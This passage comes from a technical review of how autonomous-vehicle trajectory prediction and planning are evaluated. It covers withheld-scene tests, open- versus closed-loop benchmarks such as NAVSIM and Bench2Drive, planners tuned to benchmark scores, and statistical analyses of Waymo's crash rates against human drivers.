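Withholding safety-relevant scenes produced the smallest rise in minFDE of the three tests and the only rise in collisions. The contrast was even sharper in the original *SafeShift* experiment, which withheld the top 20% of about 170,000 scenes. MTR's minFDE was 1.59 m on both the validation and the withheld scenes, but its collision measure, defined slightly differently, rose from 0.044 to 0.100. A developer who looked only at distance errors would have missed this increase. Some of it comes from the scenes themselves, because the recorded paths also came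 into contact more often by this measure (0.017 in the withheld scenes against 0.005 in the validation scenes). Subtracting those figures still leaves a rise from 0.039 to 0.083.

Stoler and colleagues then retrained MTR to give more weight to risky scenes and to favour forecasts without collisions. The collision measure on the withheld scenes fell by 14%, but minFDE rose by 20%, to 1.91 m. Planners show a similar conflict between matching the recorded path and avoiding danger. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three planners on 151 difficult scenes from *WOD-E2E*. The planner whose paths stayed closest to the human driver's, with an average error of 2.44 m, added a new danger in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the planner furthest away, at 2.62 m.

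### Harder scenes or unfamiliar ones?

Error may rise on withheld scenes because the model had too little training on similar scenes, or because those scenes are harder for any model, however well trained. *ControlledShifts* could have separated these causes by training a second copy of each model on a random mix of scenes and testing it on the same withheld scenes, much as tests across datasets use a locally trained model as the standard. It does not include this comparison.

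The results from the random split are a partial substitute. In the safety test, Wayformer's minFDE was 2.11 m on the validation scenes and 2.36 m on the withheld ones, a rise of 11%. Its error on a random test set was 2.33 m, so it did almost as well on risky scenes it had never trained on as on a random sample. Most of the gap arose because removing the risky scenes made the validation set easier. SceneTransformer did slightly better on the withheld scenes than on the random ones (4.14 m against 4.33 m), while AutoBot did much worse (3.35 m against 2.50 m).

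The increase in collisions is better supported. All four transformer models had a higher collision measure on the risky scenes than on the random test set, from 8% higher for Wayformer to twice as high for AutoBot. The rise in minFDE in the background-agent test is also better supported, since all four models' errors were 18% to 34% higher than on the random test set.

Chance could also have affected the results, because the team trained each model only once per split. In the road-layout test, the baseline had a minFDE of 8.0 m on the validation scenes and 7.7 m on the withheld ones, compared with about 10.6 m on both parts of the random split. The scenes all come from the same collection, so the two parts can't both be that much easier than the whole. The baseline must have trained better that time, through luck or a more helpful set of examples. If one run can shift a result by a quarter,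 a difference of a few percent between models is weak evidence that one is better.

### The quality and stability scores

*ControlledShifts* gives each model two scores, one for quality and one for stability. Both are based on ratios that divide a reference error by the model's error, so a value above 1 is an improvement on the reference. The reference is the simple baseline's error for quality and the same model's error on the random split for stability. Each score is the geometric mean of the ratios for the validation and withheld scenes, averaged over five metrics.

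Wayformer's minFDE in the safety test gives

- quality: √[(10.96 / 2.11) × (11.29 / 2.36)] ≈ 5.0
- stability: √[(2.31 / 2.11) × (2.33 / 2.36)] ≈ 1.04.

Wayformer was about five times as accurate as the baseline. Its error rose on the withheld scenes, but its stability score is still above 1 because its improvement on the easier validation scenes outweighed that rise. A score above 1 therefore does not rule out a loss of accuracy on risky scenes.

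The quality score has a similar weakness. On the collision measure, Wayformer's ratio in the safety test was only about 0.87, which means it came too close to other road users more often than a network that ignores them. Its quality score, which averages this ratio with the other four metrics, was still 3.26, the highest of any model in that test. The separate errors are more useful than either score for judging safety.

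### Using the method on closed data

An operator could run tests like these on its own logs and publish only the rules, the number of scenes and the errors. Much of the software already exists. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides tools that calculate safety scores for any dataset once a developer has written code to convert its format. The lead researcher did the work during an internship at Stack AV, a self-driving truck company. Waymo already makes one deliberate split of this kind in *WOD-E2E*, where some cities, whose names it withholds, appear only in the test set.

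Results from different operators would not be directly comparable. A rule that withholds the top 15% picks scenes that are risky relative to the rest of the operator's collection, so they could still be quite mild. When the *ScenarioCharacterization* team scored 5,000 scenes from each of three datasets, most scenes in each scored low, but WOMD had many more high scores than Argoverse 2. The toolkit also adjusts its thresholds and weights to each dataset. Outside reviewers would need to fix these settings in advance, or an operator could choose the split on which its model looks best.

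Withholding scenes also means training a new model without them. The result shows how that type of model performs in unfamiliar situations, but the operator has presumably trained the model in its cars on every difficult scene it could find. For the model in the cars, a breakdown of results by type of situation is more informative, as long as the test scenes were not in its training set.

Neither approach can show how a model handles situations that are not in the logs. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found no pedestrians or cyclists in their WOMD test data who stood still throughout the observed second, so they could not test whether a model predicts when a waiting pedestrian will step out. Their strict definition of standing still, a speed of at most 1 cm per second, may have excluded some people who were waiting. The what-if scores go slightly beyond the logs, but they cover only cases where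 someone already in the scene fails to react.

Finding out what a dataset lacks takes data from elsewhere. For *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), Zhang, Chung and colleagues filmed driverless robotaxis in and around Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023 and compared their movements with those of the self-driving cars in WOMD. Short gaps to the vehicle in front and sharp braking were more common in the Phoenix footage. Splitting WOMD differently could not have revealed that it had too few of these cases, because every part would have had the same shortage.

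The cause is uncertain because WOMD's recordings date from before 2021, include other cities and have smoothed tracks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the robotaxis' driving software had also changed in the meantime. Their sample had only 38 cases of following another car and 13 lane changes, and their significance tests probably overstate the certainty because they reuse each case in hundreds of comparisons. Still, outsiders could run the same check on a closed collection if the operator published the distribution of gaps and braking in its logs for them to compare with their own footage of its cars.

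## Whether better forecasts mean better driving

The tests on other fleets' data and on withheld scenes all compared forecasts with recordings, so they leave open the third of the four claims, that better forecasts make the car drive better. Most researchers who have connected prediction models to planners and let the cars drive, usually in a simulator, found that a model's rank on recordings is a poor guide to how well the car drives. Waymo, however, found that forecasting and driving scores improve together as models grow. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things.

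### What a recording cannot judge

The other road users in a recording can't react to what the self-driving car does. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the dynamics gap. A different prediction model leads the planner to a different move, other drivers respond to that move, and their responses change the paths the model has to forecast.

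Scoring against a recording also counts sensible alternatives as errors. At 8 m/s, a car that passes a parked lorry one second earlier than the human driver did is 8 m from the recorded position, though both manoeuvres may be safe. Scoring only the closest of several forecasts reduces this problem for prediction models, but *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) points out that this rewards "lucky" guesses. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, describes a further problem for planners. A replay ties the car's progress to the recording, so it can't reveal whether a planner gains safety by driving very slowly.

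Finally, open-loop tests don't show how small errors build up. A car moving at 10 m/s and pointing 4° off course drifts sideways by 0.7 m every second. In an open-loop test, each new scene starts from the human driver's position, so the drift never accumulates. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from wherever its errors have taken it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a car can then reach situations that are rare in its training data, make larger errors there, and end up off its route or in a collision.

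Separate prediction models have a related problem. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) note that forecasting competitions require one forecast for each road user in each scene, whereas a car makes new forecasts continuously. If the most likely forecast for a van keeps switching between "turns off" and "goes straight", each forecast may be reasonable on its own, but the planner may alternate between accelerating and braking.

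### The 2023 experiment

Tran and colleagues drove a simulated car with each of eight prediction models in SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real street maps with dense traffic. The models ranged from a rule that every road user keeps a constant velocity to two neural networks that use the map. The team trained the models that needed it on recordings from the same simulator, so a change of city or sensors can't explain any difference between the recordings and the drives.

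The researchers tested each prediction model with two planners, using 50 routes of about 50 m for each pairing. One planner, RVO, treats the forecasts as certain and plans only a short time ahead. The other, DESPOT, considers many possible futures and allows for other road users' reactions. The driving score was the average of speed, smoothness and safety, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For safety, the researchers counted how often another road user came within 1 m of the car, because DESPOT rarely caused actual collisions.

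If accurate forecasts led to better driving, the correlation between forecast error and driving score would be close to −1. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0 with RVO and +0.65 with DESPOT when the average error is measured on recordings. A positive correlation would mean that worse forecasts went with better driving, but with only eight models it could easily be due to chance. When the researchers measured the same error during the drives, the correlations were about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT.

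They conclude that the dynamics gap is the main reason scores on recordings fail to match driving performance. The evidence is stronger with DESPOT than with RVO. With RVO, scoring the best of six forecasts instead of a single one improved the correlation by 0.70, almost as much as the 0.77 gained by measuring the error during the drives. Measuring the error during a drive also doesn't save the work of a driving test, because someone still has to run the drive.

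Computing time also affected the driving scores. The researchers ran DESPOT in real time, then gave it 10 and 30 times as long for each decision. The table shows the scores for four of the eight models (higher is better).

| Prediction model | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
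| LSTM (small neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (transformer with map) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Social KNN (looks up similar past cases) | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, the constant-velocity rule produced the best driving of the eight prediction methods, because it ran quickly and left the planner more time to search for a good move. When the time allowed was 30 times as long, its lead over HiVT shrank from 0.137 to 0.008.

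The exact scores are dated because the team used older graphics cards, and an operator would work much harder to make its model fast. The road users in SUMMIT also follow a programmed motion model, which may make them easier for a simple rule to predict than real drivers. However, a late forecast is less useful on any hardware, and the usual accuracy metrics don't measure how long a forecast takes.

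### Newer models with two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues, from the car-parts supplier Continental and two German universities, ran a similar test with MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, the three models from the UniTraj experiments. They added a smaller version of each, with 50% to 86% fewer parameters. They trained all six models on four public datasets, then used them to drive in the simulator that comes with nuPlan, a dataset not included in the training.

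The team paired each model with two planners. The single-forecast planner uses only the most likely path of each road user. The contingency planner makes a separate plan for each of several possible behaviours, but all the plans start the same way, so the car can delay choosing between them until the situation is clearer.

Most driving involves little interaction, so the researchers looked for scenes in which the self-driving car and another road user would reach the point where their paths meet at nearly the same time. For distances d₁ and d₂ to that point and speeds v₁ and v₂, the time difference is

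|d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂|

A car 30 m away at 10 m/s would arrive in three seconds, and a cyclist 10 m away at 5 m/s would arrive in two, a difference of one second. The researchers chose 50 scenes in which this difference fell to three seconds or less. The table lists the models by their accuracy on recordings. Driving scores run from 0 to 1, and the table includes only collisions in which the self-driving car was at fault.

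| Forecasts from | Parameters (millions) | minFDE on recordings | Score, single-forecast planner | Score, contingency planner | Collisions in 50 scenes, contingency planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The recording itself (perfect) | – | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 1.07 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 1.15 m | 0.693 | 0.836 | 2 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 1.27 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 4 |
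| MTR | 65.2 | 1.31 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 1.40 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 1 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 | 3.20 m | 0.580 | 0.805 | 2 |

MTR-Mini came fifth of the six neural models on recordings but produced the best driving with the contingency planner. Changing the planner affected driving more than changing the model. Switching planners raised MTR-Mini's score by 0.15, while the six models' scores with the contingency planner differed by at most 0.06. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner caused collisions in six of the 50 scenes.

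Accuracy did matter up to a point. With the contingency planner, simple rules that ignore the map scored only 0.748, and driving got noticeably worse once the average error during a drive exceeded about 1.3 m. Steadier forecasts may also help. AutoBot's forecasts changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as those of MTR and Wayformer, and it scored especially low with the single-forecast planner. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between steadiness and driving quality, but they used other planners.

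Fifty scenes are too few to rank models this close in performance, because a difference of one collision versus four could be chance. With the single-forecast planner, MTR-Mini and the full MTR scored the same, and MTR-Mini had eight collisions to the full model's six. These results contradict the claim by Bouzidi and colleagues that MTR-Mini "consistently outperforms" the full model. It is safer to conclude that the full model's 9 cm advantage on recordings brought no visible benefit on the road.

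The other road users in this test also replayed their recorded movements, so they did not react when the car ended up in a new position. *MDG* (2025) reports nuPlan scores for planners tested with replayed traffic and with traffic that reacts. When the traffic reacted, one learned planner's score fell from 89.87 to 82.80 on a 100-point scale, while the score of a planner built with knowledge of the scoring rules barely changed (92.84 to 92.12). The reactive traffic follows a simple formula for keeping a distance, which *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces with a learned model of driver behaviour. So the result of a closed-loop test depends partly on how well the simulated drivers imitate real ones.

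*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested three prediction models with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenes. For each model, scenes with more accurate forecasts tended to have lower driving scores, with correlations of −0.34 to −0.42. These correlations compare easy scenes with hard ones for the same model, so they don't show whether a more accurate model would drive better or worse. Fast traffic, for example, produces larger errors in metres but also shortens travel times, which raises the driving score. The correlation between accuracy and collisions was close to zero.

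Da and colleagues propose a combined score that gives credit for a wide spread of forecasts in critical scenes and for accuracy in simple ones. The score's correlation with driving performance is 0.18 to 0.27, which is in the right direction but too weak for the score to replace a driving test.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Some newer benchmarks still use recordings, which are convenient, but don't score by distance error. The best known is NAVSIM, in which Poh and colleagues found the overlap between training and test locations. It tests planners, most of them end-to-end systems that turn camera images into a path for the car itself, so its results don't directly measure how well a model forecasts the movements of other road users.

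In its first version, NAVSIM takes a single recorded moment, simulates the planner's next four seconds among replayed traffic, and calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0. A plan with progress of 0.8 and full marks for everything else scores 11/12, or about 0.92.

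Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets and reactive traffic. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes its route after hitting another vehicle scores 60 out of 100, the same as a car that stops safely after 60% of the route. The score therefore does not measure safety directly.

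In May 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two benchmarks using published results for 15 planners, eight of which had scores on both. Across those eight, the rank correlation between the benchmarks was 0.90. Distance from the human driver's path was a much weaker predictor of driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, but the figures it prints give −0.14. Both values are too weak to distinguish from no relationship.

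DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2, the top two planners, swapped places between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and SafeDrive fell from third to fifth, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, which they believe led to penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful, because in their own results SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the planners that overtook it, and the version of the Bench2Drive rules used for these scores does not include slow driving in the driving score.

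The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it is based on eight planners that differ in sensors, networks and training data. The researchers also report that a planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs, and the top two planners were only six points apart.

A high rank correlation also doesn't show how well the planners drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 turns at junctions from three simulators that rebuild real streets from recordings. Four planners with NAVSIM scores close to a human driver's passed 86% to 95% of the turns in NAVSIM but between 9% and 68% in the closed-loop simulators, even though the rule for passing there was more lenient. Of the four, the planner with the lowest score on NAVSIM's second version passed the most turns in Odyssey, the only simulator that no team had used to develop its planner.

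Small heading errors caused many of the failures. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction, three planners failed 18% to 32% of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. Correcting each plan by the car's current heading error fixed about half of the failed turns. NAVSIM can't detect this weakness because all its test positions lie on or near the human driver's path.

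### Training a planner on the score

A score can also become a weaker guide to good driving once developers train on it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) examined this problem. Like the NAVSIM comparison, it studied planners. For most of them, it compared a version trained to imitate human drivers with one trained further by trial and error, using the NAVSIM score or something close to it as the reward.

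The researchers first looked for behaviour that the score misses. The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. They built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical in every scored respect, but one path in each pair ran against the traffic for an average of 8.8 m. The scores differed by only 0.00002. Training on the score made this fault slightly more common in some planners. ReCogDrive-2B's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with the direction of traffic fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so training on the score does not always have this effect.

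NAVSIM scores comfort as pass or fail, and only 0.14% of cases failed, so a jerky plan usually gets the same comfort score as a smooth one. It scores the movement of a simulated car after a controller has tried to follow the plan, and the controller smooths out many of the jerks.

The researchers then let the planners drive for four seconds in 288 difficult scenes, making a new plan every half second. They ran the test in two ways: with a simulated controller steering a simple model of a car, and with "playback", where the car jumped to exactly the position in the plan. Further training raised ReCogDrive-2B's score from 0.580 to 0.798 with the controller but lowered it from 0.688 to 0.452 with playback. Two of the other four planners showed the same reversal. For one of them, Qwen-Drive, the number of times the car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111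 with playback.

This shows that a technical detail of the simulator can determine whether a change counts as progress, so anyone who relies on a closed-loop score needs to know how the simulator moves the car. It does not show that the trained planners would do worse on real roads. Real cars have controllers and can't jump between positions, so the controller version is more realistic.

### Why Waymo found a closer link

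Forecasts and simulated driving improved together in Waymo's scaling study, which did not mix different model designs. Baniodeh and colleagues, who ran the study, say that earlier comparisons, including the test by Bouzidi's team, did mix designs. They say this could have obscured the link between better forecasts and better driving, as could differences in model size and training objective. They suspect that the simplicity of their own design helped to produce the clear result.

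An invented example shows how both findings can hold. In design A, a small model has an error of 1.4 m and fails in 50 scenes, and a large model has an error of 1.2 m and fails in 40. In design B, the small model has an error of 1.1 m and fails in 80 scenes, and the large model has an error of 1.0 m and fails in 70. Within each design, the model with the lower error fails in fewer scenes. But a developer who picked the design with the lower error would choose B, which fails in more scenes than A.

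The explanation fits much of the evidence, including Tran and colleagues' comparison of a constant-velocity rule with neural networks. It also fits the reversals after training on the NAVSIM score, because the training objective changed while the network stayed the same. Wang, Jiang and colleagues go too far when they write that Waymo showed the link breaking down between architectures, since Waymo tested only one architecture.

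The results for the small models in *Closing the Loop* are harder to explain this way. The full and reduced versions of MTR shared a design, a training objective and the same data, yet the more accurate version drove no better. However, the two versions differed only slightly in accuracy and were tested on only 50 scenes, while Waymo varied its training budget more than a hundredfold. A weak relationship that appears over such a wide range could easily disappear when only two similar models are compared.

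Two features of Waymo's test also made a close link between forecasting and driving results more likely. The test had no separate planner that might fail to use better forecasts, and the failure count depends mostly on how well the model imitates the human driver, which is close to what an open-loop test measures. A study with one design, a wide range of scales, a separate planner and a separate count of collisions would help to show whether better forecasts mean better driving.

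The results therefore don't contradict each other. An operator that scales up a single model design can reasonably expect lower forecast error to go with better driving, though it still has to check. Forecast error is a poor basis for choosing between designs or training objectives.

### Repeatable scores and tuning to them

Repeating a test on a public benchmark can expose mistakes and selective reporting, but it won't reveal that the metric leaves out something important. For example, everyone who tests the wrong-way plans on the original NAVSIM will get the same high score.

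The differences at the top of forecasting leaderboards are also very small. Bouzidi and colleagues report that less than 15 cm separates the best 100 entries on Argoverse 2, and 8 cm separates the best 20 on Waymo's leaderboard. In their own experiment, differences of this size disappeared when the models were tested on a different dataset. The full versions of MTR and Wayformer beat the small versions by 9 cm and 8 cm on the datasets they had trained on, but did no better on nuPlan. The researchers suspect that the larger models had fitted their training data too closely.

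Hidden test servers stop teams from training on the answers or miscalculating their own scores. But every submission reveals a little about the test set. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of a model, whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The best will look about 1.9 cm better than the average, and the team may mistake this for progress. Limiting the number of submissions reduces the effect, and using a fresh test set only once removes it.

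Developers can still build their systems around the metric when a server hides the answers, because the metric is public. Hiding the answers also doesn't add situations in which the car has already gone off course. To include those, the organisers could ask teams to upload the model itself and let it drive in hidden simulated scenes.

Teams can tune to closed-loop benchmarks too. In the LaWanle tests, five planners had a "home" simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, they passed 64% of the turns on their home simulator and 36% on the others. Not all of this gap comes from tuning, because two of the five had HUGSIM as their home simulator, and planners from other teams also did fairly well on it. UniAD, whose developers had used none of the three simulators, passed 57% of the turns on HUGSIM and less than 10% on each of the other two.

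More detailed reporting would make such problems easier to spot. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting a success rate for each type of manoeuvre alongside the overall score. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collisions and distance errors separately for every half second of the forecast, so readers can see when one improves while the other gets worse.

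An operator that tests on closed data can tune to its own metric just as easily. Its engineers may compare hundreds of versions on the same internal scenes and choose the one that scores best, and that score will then somewhat overstate how well the version performs. Zhu and colleagues could find the gaps in NAVSIM because its scoring rules and many of the planners are public. If an operator's internal score has similar gaps, only its own staff can find them.

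## Waymo's crash record and the outside studies of it

The fourth claim, that the car crashes less than human drivers, depends on a count of crashes on real roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But the institute had to take the mileage from Waymo, and it could not do the same calculation for any other company.

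### How to build a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so comparing Waymo with human drivers requires crash counts and mileage for both. These four figures come from different sources.

| Figure | Who supplies it | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | The operator, under a federal order | The published reports, apart from the parts the operator withholds |
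| Miles of self-driving cars | The operator, if it chooses to | Very little |
| Crashes of human drivers | Police, through state databases | The recorded crashes, but not those that nobody reported |
| Miles of human drivers | The Federal Highway Administration | Estimates by urban area and type of road |

Waymo discloses more than the order requires. It publishes its miles for each location and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers (Waymo, 2025). Anyone can look up a crash Waymo counted, or search the federal reports for one it left out.

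Nobody outside Waymo has a separate record of the miles its cars have driven. If Waymo had overstated them by 10%, its true crash rate would be 10% higher than the published one. That error would not change the conclusion, because Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than threefold for its true crash rate to equal the human one.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a crash. According to IIHS, drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police. Until June 2025, operators of self-driving cars had to report any contact that caused damage. Per-mile crash rates based on these reports would therefore include scratched bumpers for self-driving cars but mostly serious crashes for human drivers.

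### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the operators' descriptions of every crash from July 2021 to December 2024 for *Rise of the machines* (2026).

1. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents.
2. They excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Two more had descriptions too incomplete to judge. That left 736.
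3. For each one they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the famous name on the side of the car. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes. Waymo cars were involved in 89 of these crashes, and in 64 of those 89 the Waymo car had no human driver in it.

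For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same four urban areas. They left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. The rates in the table are crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
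| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Teoh and colleagues put the overall reduction between 60% and 75%, allowing for chance. The mix of cities hardly affects this estimate. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, where people crash most often. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's miles in each city lowers their average from 4.06 to 3.84 and gives a reduction of 67%.

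The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is too few to show much about how Waymo compares with human drivers there. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. Two crashes over that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

San Francisco has more data, but the true reduction there, estimated at 35%, could still be as small as 4% or as large as 58%. The official estimate of human driving in the San Francisco area also rose by 29% in 2024, possibly because of an error or a change in how the state reports it. If human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, the estimated reduction would be 41%. The comparison area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco. Dense city streets usually have more crashes per mile, so this mismatch probably made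 the estimated reduction too small.

### How much depends on judgement

The third step matters most. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 372 of the 736 crashes. The researchers answered "yes" for 25 of them and "maybe" for 39, and counted both groups. The next table shows how other choices would have affected the result.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
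| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | −88% |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | −68% |
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | +83% |

The human figure in the last row leaves out most minor scrapes, so the comparison is unfair. But it shows how easily someone could use the same public data to argue that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

For Waymo's true rate to equal the human one, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of its 308 minor crashes. That seems unlikely, and they had one way to check their count, since the federal reports also record police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. By these percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. The percentages therefore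 don't quite support the conclusion of Teoh and colleagues that they counted too many crashes, if anything. If 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

The operator writes the descriptions, and the researchers found redactions in nearly all of them. If the operator understated the damage, the crash would be more likely to fall into the excluded group.

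The roads also differed in ways the study could not adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Some of Waymo's advantage may come from driving on slower streets. It is impossible to tell how much, because no data exist on how many miles either group drove at each speed limit.

Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo, partly because many of its cars were empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues accept that this may be a real benefit to the public, but point out that empty robotaxis also add traffic.

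The human average used for comparison includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car can beat that average and still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver would. The researchers write that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a self-driving service "safe".

Insurance claims could fill some of these gaps. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know who was liable and what the damage cost, which crash counts don't show. Repair costs may fall by less than the number of crashes, because a light impact can ruin an expensive sensor. Claims also cover some crashes that nobody reported to the police. But Teoh and colleagues note that claims data are hard to obtain and often limited to one period and place. They cite a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles and find its results consistent with theirs, though Waymo published that study.

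### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026, including 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta. The total is more than four times the distance in the institute's study. Waymo's headline figure is a 94% reduction, but it refers to a different kind of crash from the 68% figure.

| Type of crash | IIHS, 50 million miles to December 2024 | Waymo, 221 million miles to March 2026 |
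| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely to reach the police | −68% | – |
| Any injury | −81% | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | – | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | – | −94% |

The two results are almost the same for injury crashes, the only type in both columns. Most of the apparent gap between 68% and 94% therefore comes from comparing different outcomes.

The studies also use different methods. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in a 2025 study by Waymo of its first 56.7 million miles, matched the human crash figures to the vehicle type, road type and locations of Waymo's driving. For some outcomes, Waymo's researchers also add an estimate of the crashes that people don't report, which can raise the human rate considerably. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, a recorded rate of 1.49 per million miles means a true rate of about 2.24. Teoh and colleagues instead left out the Waymo crashes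 that a human driver would probably not have reported.

The 94% figure is also based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the reduction as 45 crashes, which also implies three actual ones. Because chance can strongly affect a count this small, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82% and 99%.

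In its figures to December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 35, which again implies that three happened. The rise from 92% to 94% therefore seems to come from three more months of driving without a serious crash, and does not show that the software improved. The injury figure is much more reliable, because a reduction of 82%, or 707 crashes, implies that about 155 happened.

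### The arithmetic of rare events

Deaths are rarer still, and a fleet can drive a long way without one and prove little. Suppose that a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile and that it drives n miles. The chance of no deaths at all is e^(−rn). If that chance is less than 5%, a run of n miles without a death rules out the rate r with 95% confidence. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore

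e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 million miles without a death, for example, the true rate could still be as high as three per 100 million miles.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, used this reasoning to work out how far a fleet would have to drive. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives

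n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This agrees with the figure Kalra and Paddock published. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. At the time, Waymo's predecessor at Google had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously.

Waymo's fleet had driven 220.6 million driverless miles by March 2026, and the company says it now covers more than 4 million a week, so the total probably passed RAND's 275 million around July 2026. But RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Waymo's headline figures since then combine deaths with serious injuries, so applying RAND's formula to the newer miles requires looking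 up the fatal crashes first.

The number of miles needed also depends on the human rate used for comparison. RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads, including freeways. In the institute's study, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher partly because a crash between two cars counts twice, once for each driver. If it is used for the comparison, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

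At the same rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 50 million miles would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average. About a third of the time they would have had none, matching Waymo's clean record up to 2024.

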